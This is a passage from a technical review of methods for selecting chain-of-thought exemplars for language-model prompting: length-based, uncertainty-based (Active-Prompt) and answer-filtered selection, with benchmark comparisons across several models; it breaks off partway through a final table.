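A question can be long for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Zhou, You and colleagues (2023), in *INFORM*, call question length "more fragile to input noise" and give an example from a multiple-choice algebra set. The question asks how many defective computer chips to expect in a shipment, given a table of four earlier shipments. The table has lost its layout and become rows of dashes, which make the question longer but no harder. The solution also adds the shipments up incorrectly, to 51,000 chips and 17 defects,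 then uses the correct totals, 54,000 and 18, in the next line. Ranking by question length can easily put a problem like this in the prompt. Zhou, You and colleagues add that the longest questions also tend to resemble one another.

They instead rank questions by the entropy of the question text rather than of a model's answers. They don't say which probabilities go into the formula, but word frequencies within each question would fit the scores they give. A question of 37 different words, each used once, has an entropy of about 5.2 bits, and their example questions score between 4.7 and 5.2. If they do use word frequencies, the score still largely measures length, except that repeated words and rows of dashes add little. They also drop questions that are too similar to one already chosen.

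On four datasets without written solutions, their full method beat choosing examples by question length by an average of 2.3 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 2.8 with text-davinci-003. Most of this comes from Date Understanding, where the gains were 6.8 and 9.2 points. The average gain on the other three datasets is under a point, so question length may be unreliable mainly on datasets with odd text.

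### Smaller models and later reruns

Choosing exemplars with long reasoning chains did not help the two smaller models Fu and colleagues tested. On MultiArith, OpenAI's text-curie-001 (6.7 billion parameters) scored 3.8% with hand-written exemplars, 2.0% with random ones and 3.3% with long-chain ones. These scores are too low to show much about the exemplars. Google's Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) is a fairer test. It scored 51.5% on MultiArith with hand-written exemplars, 53.3% with random ones and 51.3% with long-chain ones, and on GSM8K it scored 21.0% with both random and long-chain exemplars. Fu and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears only in large models, but they tested only two smaller models, both from 2022 or earlier.

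Two other groups have since rerun the method on larger models as a baseline for their own methods. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the prompts from Fu and colleagues' paper, while Zhou and colleagues reimplemented the procedure. The table gives the change in accuracy with greedy decoding, in percentage points, when long-chain exemplars replaced the hand-written ones.

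| Dataset | Zheng and colleagues, text-davinci-002 | Zheng and colleagues, text-davinci-003 | Zhou and colleagues, text-davinci-003 | Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +8.1 | +10.9 | +3.9 | +1.3 |
| MultiArith | +0.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| AddSub | −3.3 | −4.3 | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| SingleEq | −2.0 | −1.2 | – | – |
| SVAMP | −2.5 | −3.6 | – | – |
| AQuA | −7.0 | +4.8 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
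| CSQA | – | – | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| StrategyQA | – | – | +1.9 | +4.5 |
| Date Understanding | – | – | −2.8 | −2.4 |

The gain on GSM8K appeared in all four columns, but its size varied. With text-davinci-003, the two groups got almost the same score with the hand-written exemplars (56.1% and 56.6%) but very different scores with the long-chain ones (67.0% and 60.4%). One possible reason is that the procedure doesn't fully determine the prompt. All eight of Fu and colleagues' GSM8K exemplars have nine steps, so the ranking probably ended in a tie, and two people following the same instructions could easily pick different problems.

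Long-chain exemplars had opposite effects on AddSub in the two reruns. Accuracy fell in Zheng and colleagues' rerun, which presumably used exemplars from another dataset because Fu and colleagues never tested AddSub. It rose in Zhou and colleagues' rerun, which took the exemplars from AddSub itself. This fits the MathQA result, where using the dataset's own problems mattered more than using long ones. It also suggests that long-chain exemplars from a hard dataset are a poor choice for an easy one. Over all six of Zheng and colleagues' datasets, they lowered text-davinci-002's average accuracy from 71.9% to 70.9%.

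GPT-3.5-Turbo, the newest model tested here, gained only 1.3 points on GSM8K. Cheng and colleagues found that models from 2024 often gain nothing on that benchmark from exemplars of any kind.

### Lengthening the chains of the same problems

Problems with long solutions are usually harder, so none of these experiments can separate the effect of chain length from that of problem difficulty. In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) kept the exemplar questions the same and had GPT-4 lengthen their reasoning chains. The added steps restated the question, explained a word in it, summarized the state so far, wrote an equation or checked the answer. For a coin-flip problem, an added step might restate that the coin starts heads up, or set heads to 1 and tails to −1.

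Jin and colleagues lengthened the reasoning chains in hand-written exemplars, which raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 64.7% to 70.1%. Doing the same to Auto-CoT's exemplars raised it from 65.8% to 78.8%. Accuracy improved in 13 of 16 comparisons across eight datasets and both sets of exemplars. When they shortened the chains by merging pairs of sentences without dropping information, accuracy fell to about the level of a zero-shot prompt.

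There are good reasons to discount the size of these gains. The scores come from whichever step count worked best on each dataset, which inflates them. The baseline is also low. Zhou and colleagues got 79.6% on GSM8K with the ordinary hand-written exemplars and a version of the same model, more than Jin and colleagues got with any of their lengthened exemplars. And some of the added steps, such as checking the answer, are real reasoning rather than padding.

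Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, raise that last objection and ran a tighter test. They changed the chain for the test question instead of the exemplars, so their results bear on exemplars only indirectly. They rewrote each chain in a short and a wordy version with the same facts and operations, blanked out the numbers, and had the model finish from there. Wordier chains helped, typically by 1 to 4 points, though many individual differences were within the margin of error. Under the heaviest blanking, filler text of the same length recovered none of the gain.

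### Longer exemplars produce longer answers

Fu and colleagues counted the steps in code-davinci-002's answers on GSM8K and MathQA and found that long-chain exemplars shifted the whole distribution towards more steps. They think this is part of why the method works, since a model that writes more steps is less likely to jump to an answer.

Exemplars may not be needed to get the benefit of longer reasoning. When Jin and colleagues added "you must think more steps" to the usual zero-shot instruction, GSM8K accuracy rose from 64.1% to 76.1%. That was six points higher than the same model scored with lengthened hand-written exemplars.

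Long exemplars cost more because they add tokens to every prompt and lead to longer answers. Eight long-chain GSM8K exemplars come to about 8,400 characters, perhaps 2,000 tokens, which is manageable. Reasoning models write much longer solutions. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that the reasoning traces used as exemplars on AIME 2025 averaged about 6,100 tokens, with the longest at 13,800. Eight traces of average length would take up about 49,000 tokens, so the paper's method uses a single exemplar per question.

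### Voting among the longest chains

Fu and colleagues then applied the same preference to the model's outputs. Their version of self-consistency samples 50 chains, ranks them by step count, and takes the most frequent answer among the *K* longest. The best *K* was usually 30 to 40, which means discarding the 10 to 20 shortest chains. Voting among the shortest chains was always worse than voting among all 50.

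The new vote produced small gains on the test sets. With long-chain exemplars already in the prompt, it raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 82.6% to 82.9% on GSM8K and from 58.6% to 60.0% on MathQA. The average gain across both models and all three math datasets was 0.8 points.

In later work on reasoning models, by contrast, shorter chains were more often correct. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 answers per question from four reasoning models and compared the answer with the shortest chain, the answer with the longest and a random one. For DeepSeek's R1-0528, average accuracy on three competition math sets was 83.3% with the shortest chain, 78.2% with a random one and 58.9% with the longest. For Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, the gap between shortest and longest was 34.5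 points. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports the same pattern in other models, whose wrong answers tended to be much longer than their right ones.

Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, built a voting rule on this. Each chain's vote gets a weight that starts as

w = 1 / (1 + eˡ),

where *l* is the chain's length in standard deviations above or below the average, and average and standard deviation come from the first question's samples. A chain one standard deviation shorter than average counts 0.73 and one that is one standard deviation longer counts 0.27. Two short chains that agree (1.46) therefore outvote three long ones (0.81). The method then adjusts the curve as it goes, using the majority answer to each question as a guess at the right one.

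This beat plain voting by about two points on average on hard benchmarks with reasoning models. It also did better on GSM8K and MathQA, the datasets Fu and colleagues used, with four ordinary models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.5%, compared with 89.6% for plain voting, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 85.8%, compared with 78.4%. The plain-voting figures in that comparison come from another paper, so differences in set-up may account for some of the larger gaps.

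Throwing chains away is riskier than giving them less weight. Taking only the shortest chain did worse on average than plain voting in both sets of tests where Parascandolo and colleagues compared the two. Voting among the three shortest, which Hassid and colleagues recommend, did better than plain voting with one model and worse with another.

Long chains are often wrong, and Wang and Reid's explanation is that models write them when an attempt is going badly, so length itself does little harm. In the raw samples from one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25. Wang and Reid also paired short and long answers that the same model had given to the same question, keeping only pairs that followed the same plan. Across 13 reasoning models, the longer answer in these pairs was only 0.5 points less accurate on 500 MATH problems.

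This may also explain why Fu and colleagues got the opposite result. The chains in their experiments were a few lines long, and the shortest had probably skipped a step. A reasoning model's longest chains run to tens of thousands of tokens and often go off track. Dropping the shortest chains could therefore help in their experiments but hurt with a reasoning model. I expect their voting rule to do more harm than good for a current model.

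None of this is direct evidence against long-chain exemplars. A long solution in a training set usually means that the problem needed many steps and somebody wrote them all out, whereas a long chain sampled from a model may only mean that the model had trouble with the problem. The difference matters when the model writes the exemplars' solutions itself, because choosing its longest attempt at each question would then tend to select incorrect solutions.

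## Choosing questions the model answers inconsistently

Step count and question length rank problems the same way for every model. Diao and colleagues instead look for the questions that one particular model finds hard. They ask it each question several times and have a person write solutions for the questions whose answers vary most. They call the method Active-Prompt, after active learning, a branch of machine learning in which people label only the data a model is least sure about. The procedure is:

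1. Draw up to 1,000 questions at random from the dataset's training set. The method doesn't use their answers or solutions.
2. Ask the model each question *k* = 10 times, with some randomness in word choice. The prompt contains the usual hand-written exemplars.
3. Compute an uncertainty score for each question from its ten answers.
4. Take the questions with the highest scores, eight for GSM8K and four to seven for some other datasets. Break ties at random.
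5. Have a person write a reasoning chain and an answer for each one.
6. Put these new exemplars before every test question, in place of the ones from step 2.

Step 2 takes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 model calls. Diao and colleagues point out that self-consistency takes more, since 40 samples for each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions require 52,760 calls. Greedy decoding needs only 1,319 calls for the whole test, so choosing the exemplars takes more than seven times as many calls as using them, but it happens only once per dataset.

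Ten samples seem to be enough, since accuracy with text-davinci-003 rose as *k* went from 1 to 10 and then levelled off. At *k* = 1 every question has only one sampled answer, so all the scores tie and the method picks questions at random. Step 2 also works with only "Let's think step by step" in place of the hand-written exemplars. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 82.2%, though accuracy on ASDiv, another set of word problems, fell from 88.4% to 86.7%.

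### Four ways to score uncertainty

Disagreement only counts distinct answers, while entropy also reflects how they divide, so the two can rank a pair of questions in opposite orders:

| Ten answers | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight the same, two different strays (8-1-1) | 3 / 10 = 0.3 | −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64 |
| Two answers, five times each (5-5) | 2 / 10 = 0.2 | −(2 × 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69 |

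Disagreement rates the question whose answers split 8-1-1 as more uncertain, while entropy picks the one that split 5-5. Entropy seems closer to what one wants here, because the model is evenly split on the 5-5 question but has a clear favorite on the 8-1-1 question, with only two slips.

Disagreement barely works on yes/no questions because there are only two possible answers, so ten samples give a score of either 0.1 or 0.2. A large share of the pool then ties for the highest score, and breaking ties at random makes the selection almost random. For StrategyQA, whose questions all have yes/no answers, Diao and colleagues therefore took into account how often each answer appeared.

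Variance applies only to numerical answers:

s² = Σ (aⱼ − ā)² / (k − 1),

where aⱼ is the *j*-th answer and ā is the average. To keep questions with large numbers from dominating, Diao and colleagues first divide each answer by the sum of the numbers in the question. This doesn't help with outliers. Suppose the numbers in a question add up to 30 and the model answers 60 nine times and 600 once. Dividing by 30 gives nine 2s and one 20, with a variance of 32.4. If it answers 60 five times and 66 five times, the variance is 0.01. A single misplaced decimal point counts for far more than an even split.

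That may be why variance did badly. Diao and colleagues describe it as competitive with the other measures, but it scored lower than randomly chosen questions on GSM8K (75.2% vs. 78.6%) and ASDiv (86.4% vs. 87.1%), and tied with them on SingleEq, an easier set (94.0%).

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Diao and colleagues had it choose between "very confident", "confident", "not confident" and "wrong answer", and got poor results. In their example, the model had to work out how many years a car's tires will last if they rotate 725 times every 2 miles, the car covers 400 miles a month, and a tire lasts 10,440,000 rotations. The model correctly found 145,000 rotations a month, but then divided 145,000 by 10,440,000 instead of the other way round and answered 0.0139 years. The correct answer is 6 years. When asked for its confidence, the model went over the same division,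 found no error and chose "very confident".

Later models had the same problem. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reports that many models expressed high confidence in wrong solutions to simple reasoning problems. The opposite happened in one case from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). DeepSeek-V3.1 answered a common-sense question correctly in every sample but hedged with phrases such as "I think", so a score based on its wording came out low.

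Some models give access to the probabilities of their output words, which can replace the count of answers. Choosing questions this way gave gpt-3.5-turbo an accuracy of 82.3% on GSM8K, compared with 83.5% for disagreement, 83.8% for entropy and 80.1% for the hand-written exemplars. It worked worse with Llama-2-70B, because the model's probabilities were consistently too high.

Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, tried instead to identify useful examples from the model's internal activations. They placed each of about 1,000 training examples alone before every test question, then compared the resulting accuracy with statistics of the activations, such as their mean and maximum. On GSM8K and three question-answering sets, the correlation was never stronger than 0.33. They recommend signals such as model uncertainty instead, but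 did not test them.

### Uncertain questions against random ones

The right baseline for Active-Prompt is Diao and colleagues' Random-CoT, in which the same person writes solutions for the same number of training questions but picks the questions at random. Any difference should come from the choice of questions. The table gives the results with code-davinci-002 and self-consistency over 40 samples.

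| Dataset | Source of the exemplars | Hand-written | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Its own training set | 78.0 | 78.6 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| AQuA | Its own training set | 52.0 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| CSQA | Its own training set | 81.5 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 82.6 |
| StrategyQA | Its own training set | 79.8 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Last letters | Its own training set | 73.4 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 76.7 |
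| ASDiv | GSM8K | 87.8 | 87.1 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| SVAMP | GSM8K | 86.8 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| SingleEq | GSM8K | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 95.5 |

Uncertain questions beat random ones in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points when uncertainty is measured by disagreement and 2.1 when it is measured by entropy. On GSM8K the gains are 3.6 and 4.8 points, or 47 and 63 questions. AQuA's gains look similar in points but amount to five and ten questions out of 254.

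The gains are largest on the two hard math sets and small on the easier ones. Uncertain exemplars might help most with hard questions, but the difference could equally come from using in-distribution exemplars, because the easier math sets have no training questions of their own and their exemplars come from GSM8K. Diao and colleagues don't break down the results by difficulty within a dataset.

The results with text-davinci-002 look much better but need more careful interpretation. Diao and colleagues report an average gain of 7.0 points over self-consistency with the hand-written exemplars, but random questions account for 3.9 of those points. On GSM8K, the hand-written exemplars scored 58.2%, random ones 63.9% and Active-Prompt 73.2%. In the Active-Prompt run, code-davinci-002 picked the questions, and text-davinci-002 used them as exemplars.

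When text-davinci-002 picked its own questions and answered without self-consistency, it scored 48.4%, against 46.9% with the hand-written exemplars. This run had no random baseline, but in the experiments with the same model described above, random GSM8K problems scored 47.6% for Zhang and colleagues and 49.7% for Fu and colleagues, whose long-chain exemplars scored 55.4%. So there's no sign in this setting that uncertain questions did better than random ones.

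Even without self-consistency, Active-Prompt with code-davinci-002 scored 67.0% on GSM8K, 3.9 points above the hand-written exemplars and about the same as the 66.6% that Fu and colleagues got from long chains. Diao and colleagues also compared the two methods directly on gpt-3.5-turbo, where uncertain questions scored 77.1% and long chains scored 76.3%. The gap was wider on SVAMP (85.5% to 79.9%), where long chains also scored below the hand-written exemplars.

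The two methods may be picking similar problems. Most of the eight GSM8K questions that Active-Prompt chose take many steps. In one, Valerie is mailing thank-you cards, bills, rebates and job applications. Each number depends on another, and the electric bill needs two stamps. The solutions average 160 words. To test whether length explained the gain, Diao and colleagues lengthened the hand-written chains to an average of 155 words. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.2% to 69.4%, and it fell by more than 11 points on each of three easier sets.

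This result conflicts with that of Jin and colleagues, who gained 5.4 points on GSM8K by lengthening the same exemplars with a version of the same model, so the content of the added text presumably matters. The number of steps in the chosen questions could still explain part of the gain, since a wordier solution doesn't add steps to the problem itself. *Tailored Teaching with Balanced Difficulty* (2025) criticizes Active-Prompt for ignoring how complex a question is, and combines both measures for reasoning about images and text.

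### Results on newer models

In *The Power of Adaptation*, Cai, Mensah-Boateng and colleagues (2024) reran Active-Prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, with a pool of 50 questions per exemplar and self-consistency over six samples. They repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of questions, three times and averaged the scores.

Active-Prompt scores all the questions before choosing any, so it can pick near-duplicates. If a model is unsure of the world's population, it will also be unsure of how many people live on Earth, and both questions may end up in the prompt. Cai and colleagues also proposed picking only the question the model is most uncertain about, having a person solve it, adding it to the prompt, and then scoring the remaining questions again. The question about Earth should then get a low uncertainty score.

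The table gives their results with entropy.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo: random | Active-Prompt | With re-scoring | GPT-4o mini: random | Active-Prompt | With re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.5 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
| AQuA | 60.6 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 81.6 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| SVAMP | 80.6 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| StrategyQA | 74.2 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
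| CSQA | 75.6 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 83.6 |
| Last letters | 73.7 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 88.3 |

On GSM8K, Active-Prompt's lead over random questions shrank from 4.8 points in Diao and colleagues' experiments to 0.3 and 0.1 points on the two models Cai and colleagues used, a difference of four questions and one question. The smaller lead could be due to Cai and colleagues' newer models, smaller pool or fewer votes. Luck could also explain the earlier result, since Diao and colleagues don't report repeating their random baseline with different questions. On the common-sense sets, Active-Prompt still gained 1.4 to 1.8 points on both models.

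Re-scoring added 0.7 points on average with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.2 with GPT-4o mini. These gains are small for eight rounds of scoring, which take about 32,000 calls for a pool of 400 questions, compared with 4,000 for a single round. The person writing the solutions also has to wait for each round to finish.

### Borrowed questions and different annotators

Diao and colleagues think uncertainty comes mostly from the task and not from the model, which would let a cheap model choose the questions for an expensive one. Without self-consistency, text-davinci-003 scored 61.7% on GSM8K with the hand-written exemplars, 65.6% with questions picked by code-davinci-002, and 67.2% with questions it picked itself. The three methods ranked in the same order on CSQA and last-letter concatenation, so some of the benefit seems specific to the model.

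gpt-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-70B each scored higher on GSM8K with questions chosen by the other model. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 78.7% with Llama's questions and 77.1% with its own, and Llama scored 58.9% with gpt-3.5-turbo's questions and 56.9% with its own. These gaps are probably too small to mean much. The paper reports Llama's results with its own questions twice, apparently from the same set-up, and the two scores differ by 0.8 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on SingleEq. One of the SingleEq scores is higher than the score with hand-written exemplars, and the other is lower. The transfer tests also don't include random questions, so they show that borrowed questions are usable, but not that choosing them by uncertainty helped.

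Accuracy also depends on who writes the solutions. One of the co-authors wrote them for the main experiments, without trying out different versions. When Diao and colleagues instead used the solutions that crowd workers had written for GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.0%. That is half the 3.6-point gain from choosing uncertain questions, and nobody has to write new solutions if the pool already has good ones.

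Choosing questions by uncertainty also doesn't balance the answers in the prompt. Five of the six exemplars that Active-Prompt chose for StrategyQA have the answer "yes", including the first four. Wei and colleagues suspected that repeating an answer several times in a row biases a model towards it when there are only two possible answers.

### Confident errors and ambiguous questions

Active-Prompt scores a question as certain when all ten sampled answers match, even if they are wrong, so it skips questions like the potato problem if the model misreads them the same way every time. These questions arguably need an exemplar most. Self-consistency already corrects the mistake by majority vote when the samples split six to four in favor of the right answer, but it can't when every sample gives the same wrong answer.

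It is unclear whether questions the model answers inconsistently make good exemplars. The only evidence comes from text classification, where exemplars have no reasoning chains. In *Unlocking the Power of LLM Uncertainty for Active In-Context Example Selection*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked models to label each text three times and grouped the texts by the result. GPT-3.5 reached 85.4% accuracy when the exemplars were texts it had labeled inconsistently, 84.4% when they were texts it had always got wrong, and 83.7% when they were texts it had always got right. Inconsistently labeled texts also gave the highest accuracy with two smaller models, by about one percentage point.

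*Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning* (2024) instead picks examples that the model labels wrongly with high confidence. Its average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 75.4 over five tasks, compared with 67.4 for random examples. Examples that the model had labeled correctly with high confidence also did better than borderline ones, which contradicts Huang and colleagues. Unlike Active-Prompt, this approach needs the correct labels from the start.

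A model's answers may also vary because the question is unclear. One of the eight GSM8K questions is about a freelancer whose first client pays $2,000 and whose second pays "2/5 times more money than the first client". The annotator read this as $2,000 plus two fifths of that, or $2,800, which leads to an answer of $18,400. Someone who reads it as two fifths of $2,000 gets $12,400. One of the CSQA exemplars is "What happens soon after Christmas?", with the options of buying presents, summer, Easter, "see work" and Halloween. The annotator chose Easter. Another asks where to find a sloth that is not afraid of being hunted, and both "nature preserve" and "zoo" are reasonable.

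A worked example based on an unclear question teaches the model one person's guess about what the question meant. The simplest fix is for whoever writes the solutions to skip such questions and take the next ones on the list.

Mavromatis, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?*, try to avoid odd questions automatically. They keep the more uncertain half of the pool and link each question to its most similar neighbors in that half. They then repeatedly pick the question whose neighborhood contains the most questions not yet covered, so an oddly worded question with few neighbors is unlikely to be picked first. Averaged over seven datasets, with 20 solved examples to draw on, this beat the best earlier method by 4.4 points. Most of the tasks were classification, but one was math. *Effective Demonstration Annotation for In-Context Learning via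 Language Model-Based Determinantal Point Process* (2024) also suggests that noisy, high-uncertainty examples made a rival method get worse on one dataset as its budget grew.

### When to seek uncertain questions and when to avoid them

Other methods do the opposite of Active-Prompt and throw uncertain questions away. Both choices make sense, because they depend on who writes the solutions.

Diao and colleagues found that on GSM8K, ASDiv and SingleEq, accuracy falls as uncertainty rises, and took this as evidence that lowering a model's uncertainty improves its answers. The result shows only that the questions a model is uncertain about are the hard ones, but that is enough to decide between the two rules.

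If the model writes the solutions and its answers to a question split 5-5, at least half of its reasoning chains are wrong, because at most one of the two answers is right. Eight exemplars built from randomly chosen chains for such questions would include at least four wrong ones on average. Questions that the model answers consistently are much safer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) describes a method that samples several chains per question, keeps the questions with low entropy, and uses a chain with the majority answer. Liu, He and Qiu (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Orchestrated Streaming Experiences*, discard uncertain questions for the same reason.

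Solutions written by a person should be correct even when the model does badly on the question, so the main constraint is the person's time. Mavromatis and colleagues argue that this time is wasted on questions the model can already answer, since those exemplars give the model nothing new.

A model can answer a question consistently but wrongly. Selecting only uncertain questions never picks up these confident errors, though they could have been useful examples. If uncertain questions are avoided instead, the wrong answers are accepted as reliable and end up in the prompt as incorrect examples. These errors are easy to catch when the pool has known answers.

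The main evidence against seeking uncertain questions is from Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*. They compared four ways of choosing exemplars on 24 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using 15 models of up to 30 billion parameters, and choosing by uncertainty did worst overall. But they measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is how improbable the example's text is under the model. A question full of rare names has high perplexity even if the model answers it the same way every time. The smaller GPT models did better with low-perplexity exemplars, while the largest, with 20 billion parameters, had begun to do better with high-perplexity ones. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence about reasoning problems on current models.

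*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) applies the same idea to training. Before reinforcement learning, it ranks math questions by the model's uncertainty, obtains answers for the most uncertain ones and discards the least uncertain. The answers again come from outside the model, so it makes sense to choose uncertain questions.

Other methods, as Kweon and colleagues describe them, try each candidate exemplar in front of the test question and keep the ones that leave the model least uncertain about the answer. These exemplars may be easy or hard. Each candidate needs its own model run for each test question, so a pool of 1,000 candidates and the GSM8K test set would take about 1.3 million runs, compared with Active-Prompt's 10,000. These methods also score each exemplar separately, so like Active-Prompt they can fill a prompt with near-duplicates.

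## Keeping only exemplars with correct answers

When the questions in the pool have known answers, a program can catch all the model's wrong answers, including those it was confident in. Shum and colleagues use hand-written exemplars to prompt the model for one reasoning chain per question, then discard the chains whose final answer doesn't match the known one.

Keeping only correct answers takes few model calls. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly needs about 167 of them, at one call each, to fill the pool of 100 exemplars that Shum and colleagues used. Active-Prompt makes 10,000 calls to pick its eight GSM8K questions, which a person then has to solve.

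Even after filtering, the choice of exemplars matters. Shum and colleagues drew exemplars at random from their filtered pool five times for each of six datasets, and accuracy varied a lot between draws. Average accuracy was higher than with the hand-written exemplars on some datasets, including GSM8K and CSQA, but a single draw could easily do much worse.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A chain of reasoning can contain errors and still reach the correct answer, although Shum and colleagues justify the filter by assuming that it can't. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, checked the exemplars that other researchers had written by hand for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks on which language models had scored below the average person. In one arithmetic exemplar, the last step should multiply −41 by −3, but the chain replaces −41 with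 −61 for no reason and gives (−61) × (−3) as 123. That product is 183, but 123 is the correct answer to the original problem, so the exemplar would pass any check of its final answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also found errors in the exemplars for two other tasks, and the people who had written the exemplars confirmed the errors in all three tasks.

A model rarely guesses the correct answer when it is a number, but often does when there are only a few options. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60 of 100 yes/no questions and guesses on the other 40. About 20 of the guesses will be correct, so a quarter of the 80 chains that pass the filter come from guesses. With five options, about 8 guesses would pass, or 12% of the chains kept.

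The filter also discards correct chains when the dataset's answer is wrong, which probably happens more often in noisy datasets such as MathQA. If the model misreads a question the same way every time, as text-davinci-002 may do with the potato problems, every chain for that question fails and the question drops out of the pool. This keeps the mistake out of the prompt, but the prompt also has no exemplar showing how to avoid it.

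### The filter favors easy questions

Suppose a pool has 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. After filtering, 90 easy and 30 hard questions remain, so a pool that was half easy is now three-quarters easy. Eight exemplars drawn from it at random would include six easy ones on average.

Keeping only exemplars with correct answers works against choosing problems with long solutions. The model makes more mistakes on those problems, so when it writes the solutions itself, the filter tends to remove the ones that Fu and colleagues would pick.

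Letting the model try each question several times, and keeping it if any attempt gets the right answer, reduces the bias. If every attempt at a hard question has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. In the invented pool, that gives:

| Attempts per question | Easy questions kept | Hard questions kept | Easy share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
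| 1 | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 3 | 100 | 66 | 60% |
| 5 | 100 | 83 | 55% |
| 10 | 100 | 97 | 51% |

A real pool would improve more slowly, because a model gets some hard questions right nearly every time and others never. Extra attempts also make a lucky correct answer more likely. On a yes/no question, ten guesses will almost certainly include a correct one, so retrying makes the filter useless for such questions.

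A simpler correction is to filter first and then take a fixed number of exemplars from each difficulty level. Thirty hard questions are enough for a prompt that needs four, though they will still be the easier of the hard questions, since the model could solve them.

### How much wrong exemplars hurt

Filtering matters only if wrong exemplars lower accuracy, and a few often don't. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of wrong exemplars in prompts for MultiArith. When the exemplars came from different clusters, as in Auto-CoT, accuracy dropped little even with half of them wrong. It fell more when all the exemplars came from the test question's own cluster, presumably another case of similar exemplars misleading the model. The experiment covered only MultiArith, an easy dataset on which text-davinci-002 already does well with only the step-by-step instruction, so exemplars had little room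 to improve accuracy.

Mismatched parts do far more damage than wrong answers alone. Zhang and colleagues shuffled one part of the eight hand-written exemplars at a time, moving each question, chain or answer to a different exemplar. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, did the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo and three exemplars, on tasks that included base-9 addition and working out family relations.

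| Exemplars | MultiArith (Zhang and colleagues) | Base-9 addition (Zhou, Tao and colleagues) | Family relations (Zhou, Tao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.7 | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| Questions shuffled | 73.8 | 45.5 | 38.7 |
| Chains shuffled | 43.8 | 34.5 | 39.7 |
| Answers shuffled | 17.0 | 35.7 | 39.8 |
| None | 78.7 | 7.2 | 40.0 |

On MultiArith, shuffling the answers paired each reasoning chain with an unrelated result, and accuracy fell to 17.0%, compared with 33.8% for exemplars without reasoning chains. Shuffling the questions reduced accuracy the least, probably because each chain still led to its own answer, but even this did worse than the step-by-step instruction with no exemplars.

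On base-9 addition, by contrast, shuffling the questions lowered the score by less than a point. Every question is the same kind of sum, so a chain from another exemplar still shows the right procedure. Zhou, Tao and colleagues conclude that shuffled exemplars are still better than none, which holds for base-9 addition but not for family relations, where all three shuffles scored slightly below the zero-shot prompt.

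Models also produce such mismatches on their own. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, Wendy bakes 4 cupcakes and 29 cookies for a sale and takes 24 home, so she sells 9. The model wrote an equation, left it unsolved and answered 29. With this exemplar in the prompt, it made the same mistake on one of the potato problems, writing an equation that did not lead to a solution and answering 72 minutes instead of 48. Auto-CoT's rule that the final answer must appear in the chain targets this kind of failure, but it would not have excluded the pastry exemplar, because 29 appears in that chain as the number of cookies.

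### Invalid steps with the right answer

An exemplar can also reach the right answer through reasoning that makes no sense. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the eight hand-written exemplars with invalid reasoning. In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid chain adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid chain calculates that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, then that 10 + 35 = 45, and finally that 45 − 6 = 39 are left, with no source for the 6. Seven of the eight invalid exemplars would pass the answer filter, and the eighth, about golf balls, ends in 37 instead of 33.

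Wang, Min and colleagues also tried chains with their steps out of order, and chains with wording from another problem and random numbers. They tested each version on 800 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding.

| Exemplars | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid chains | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
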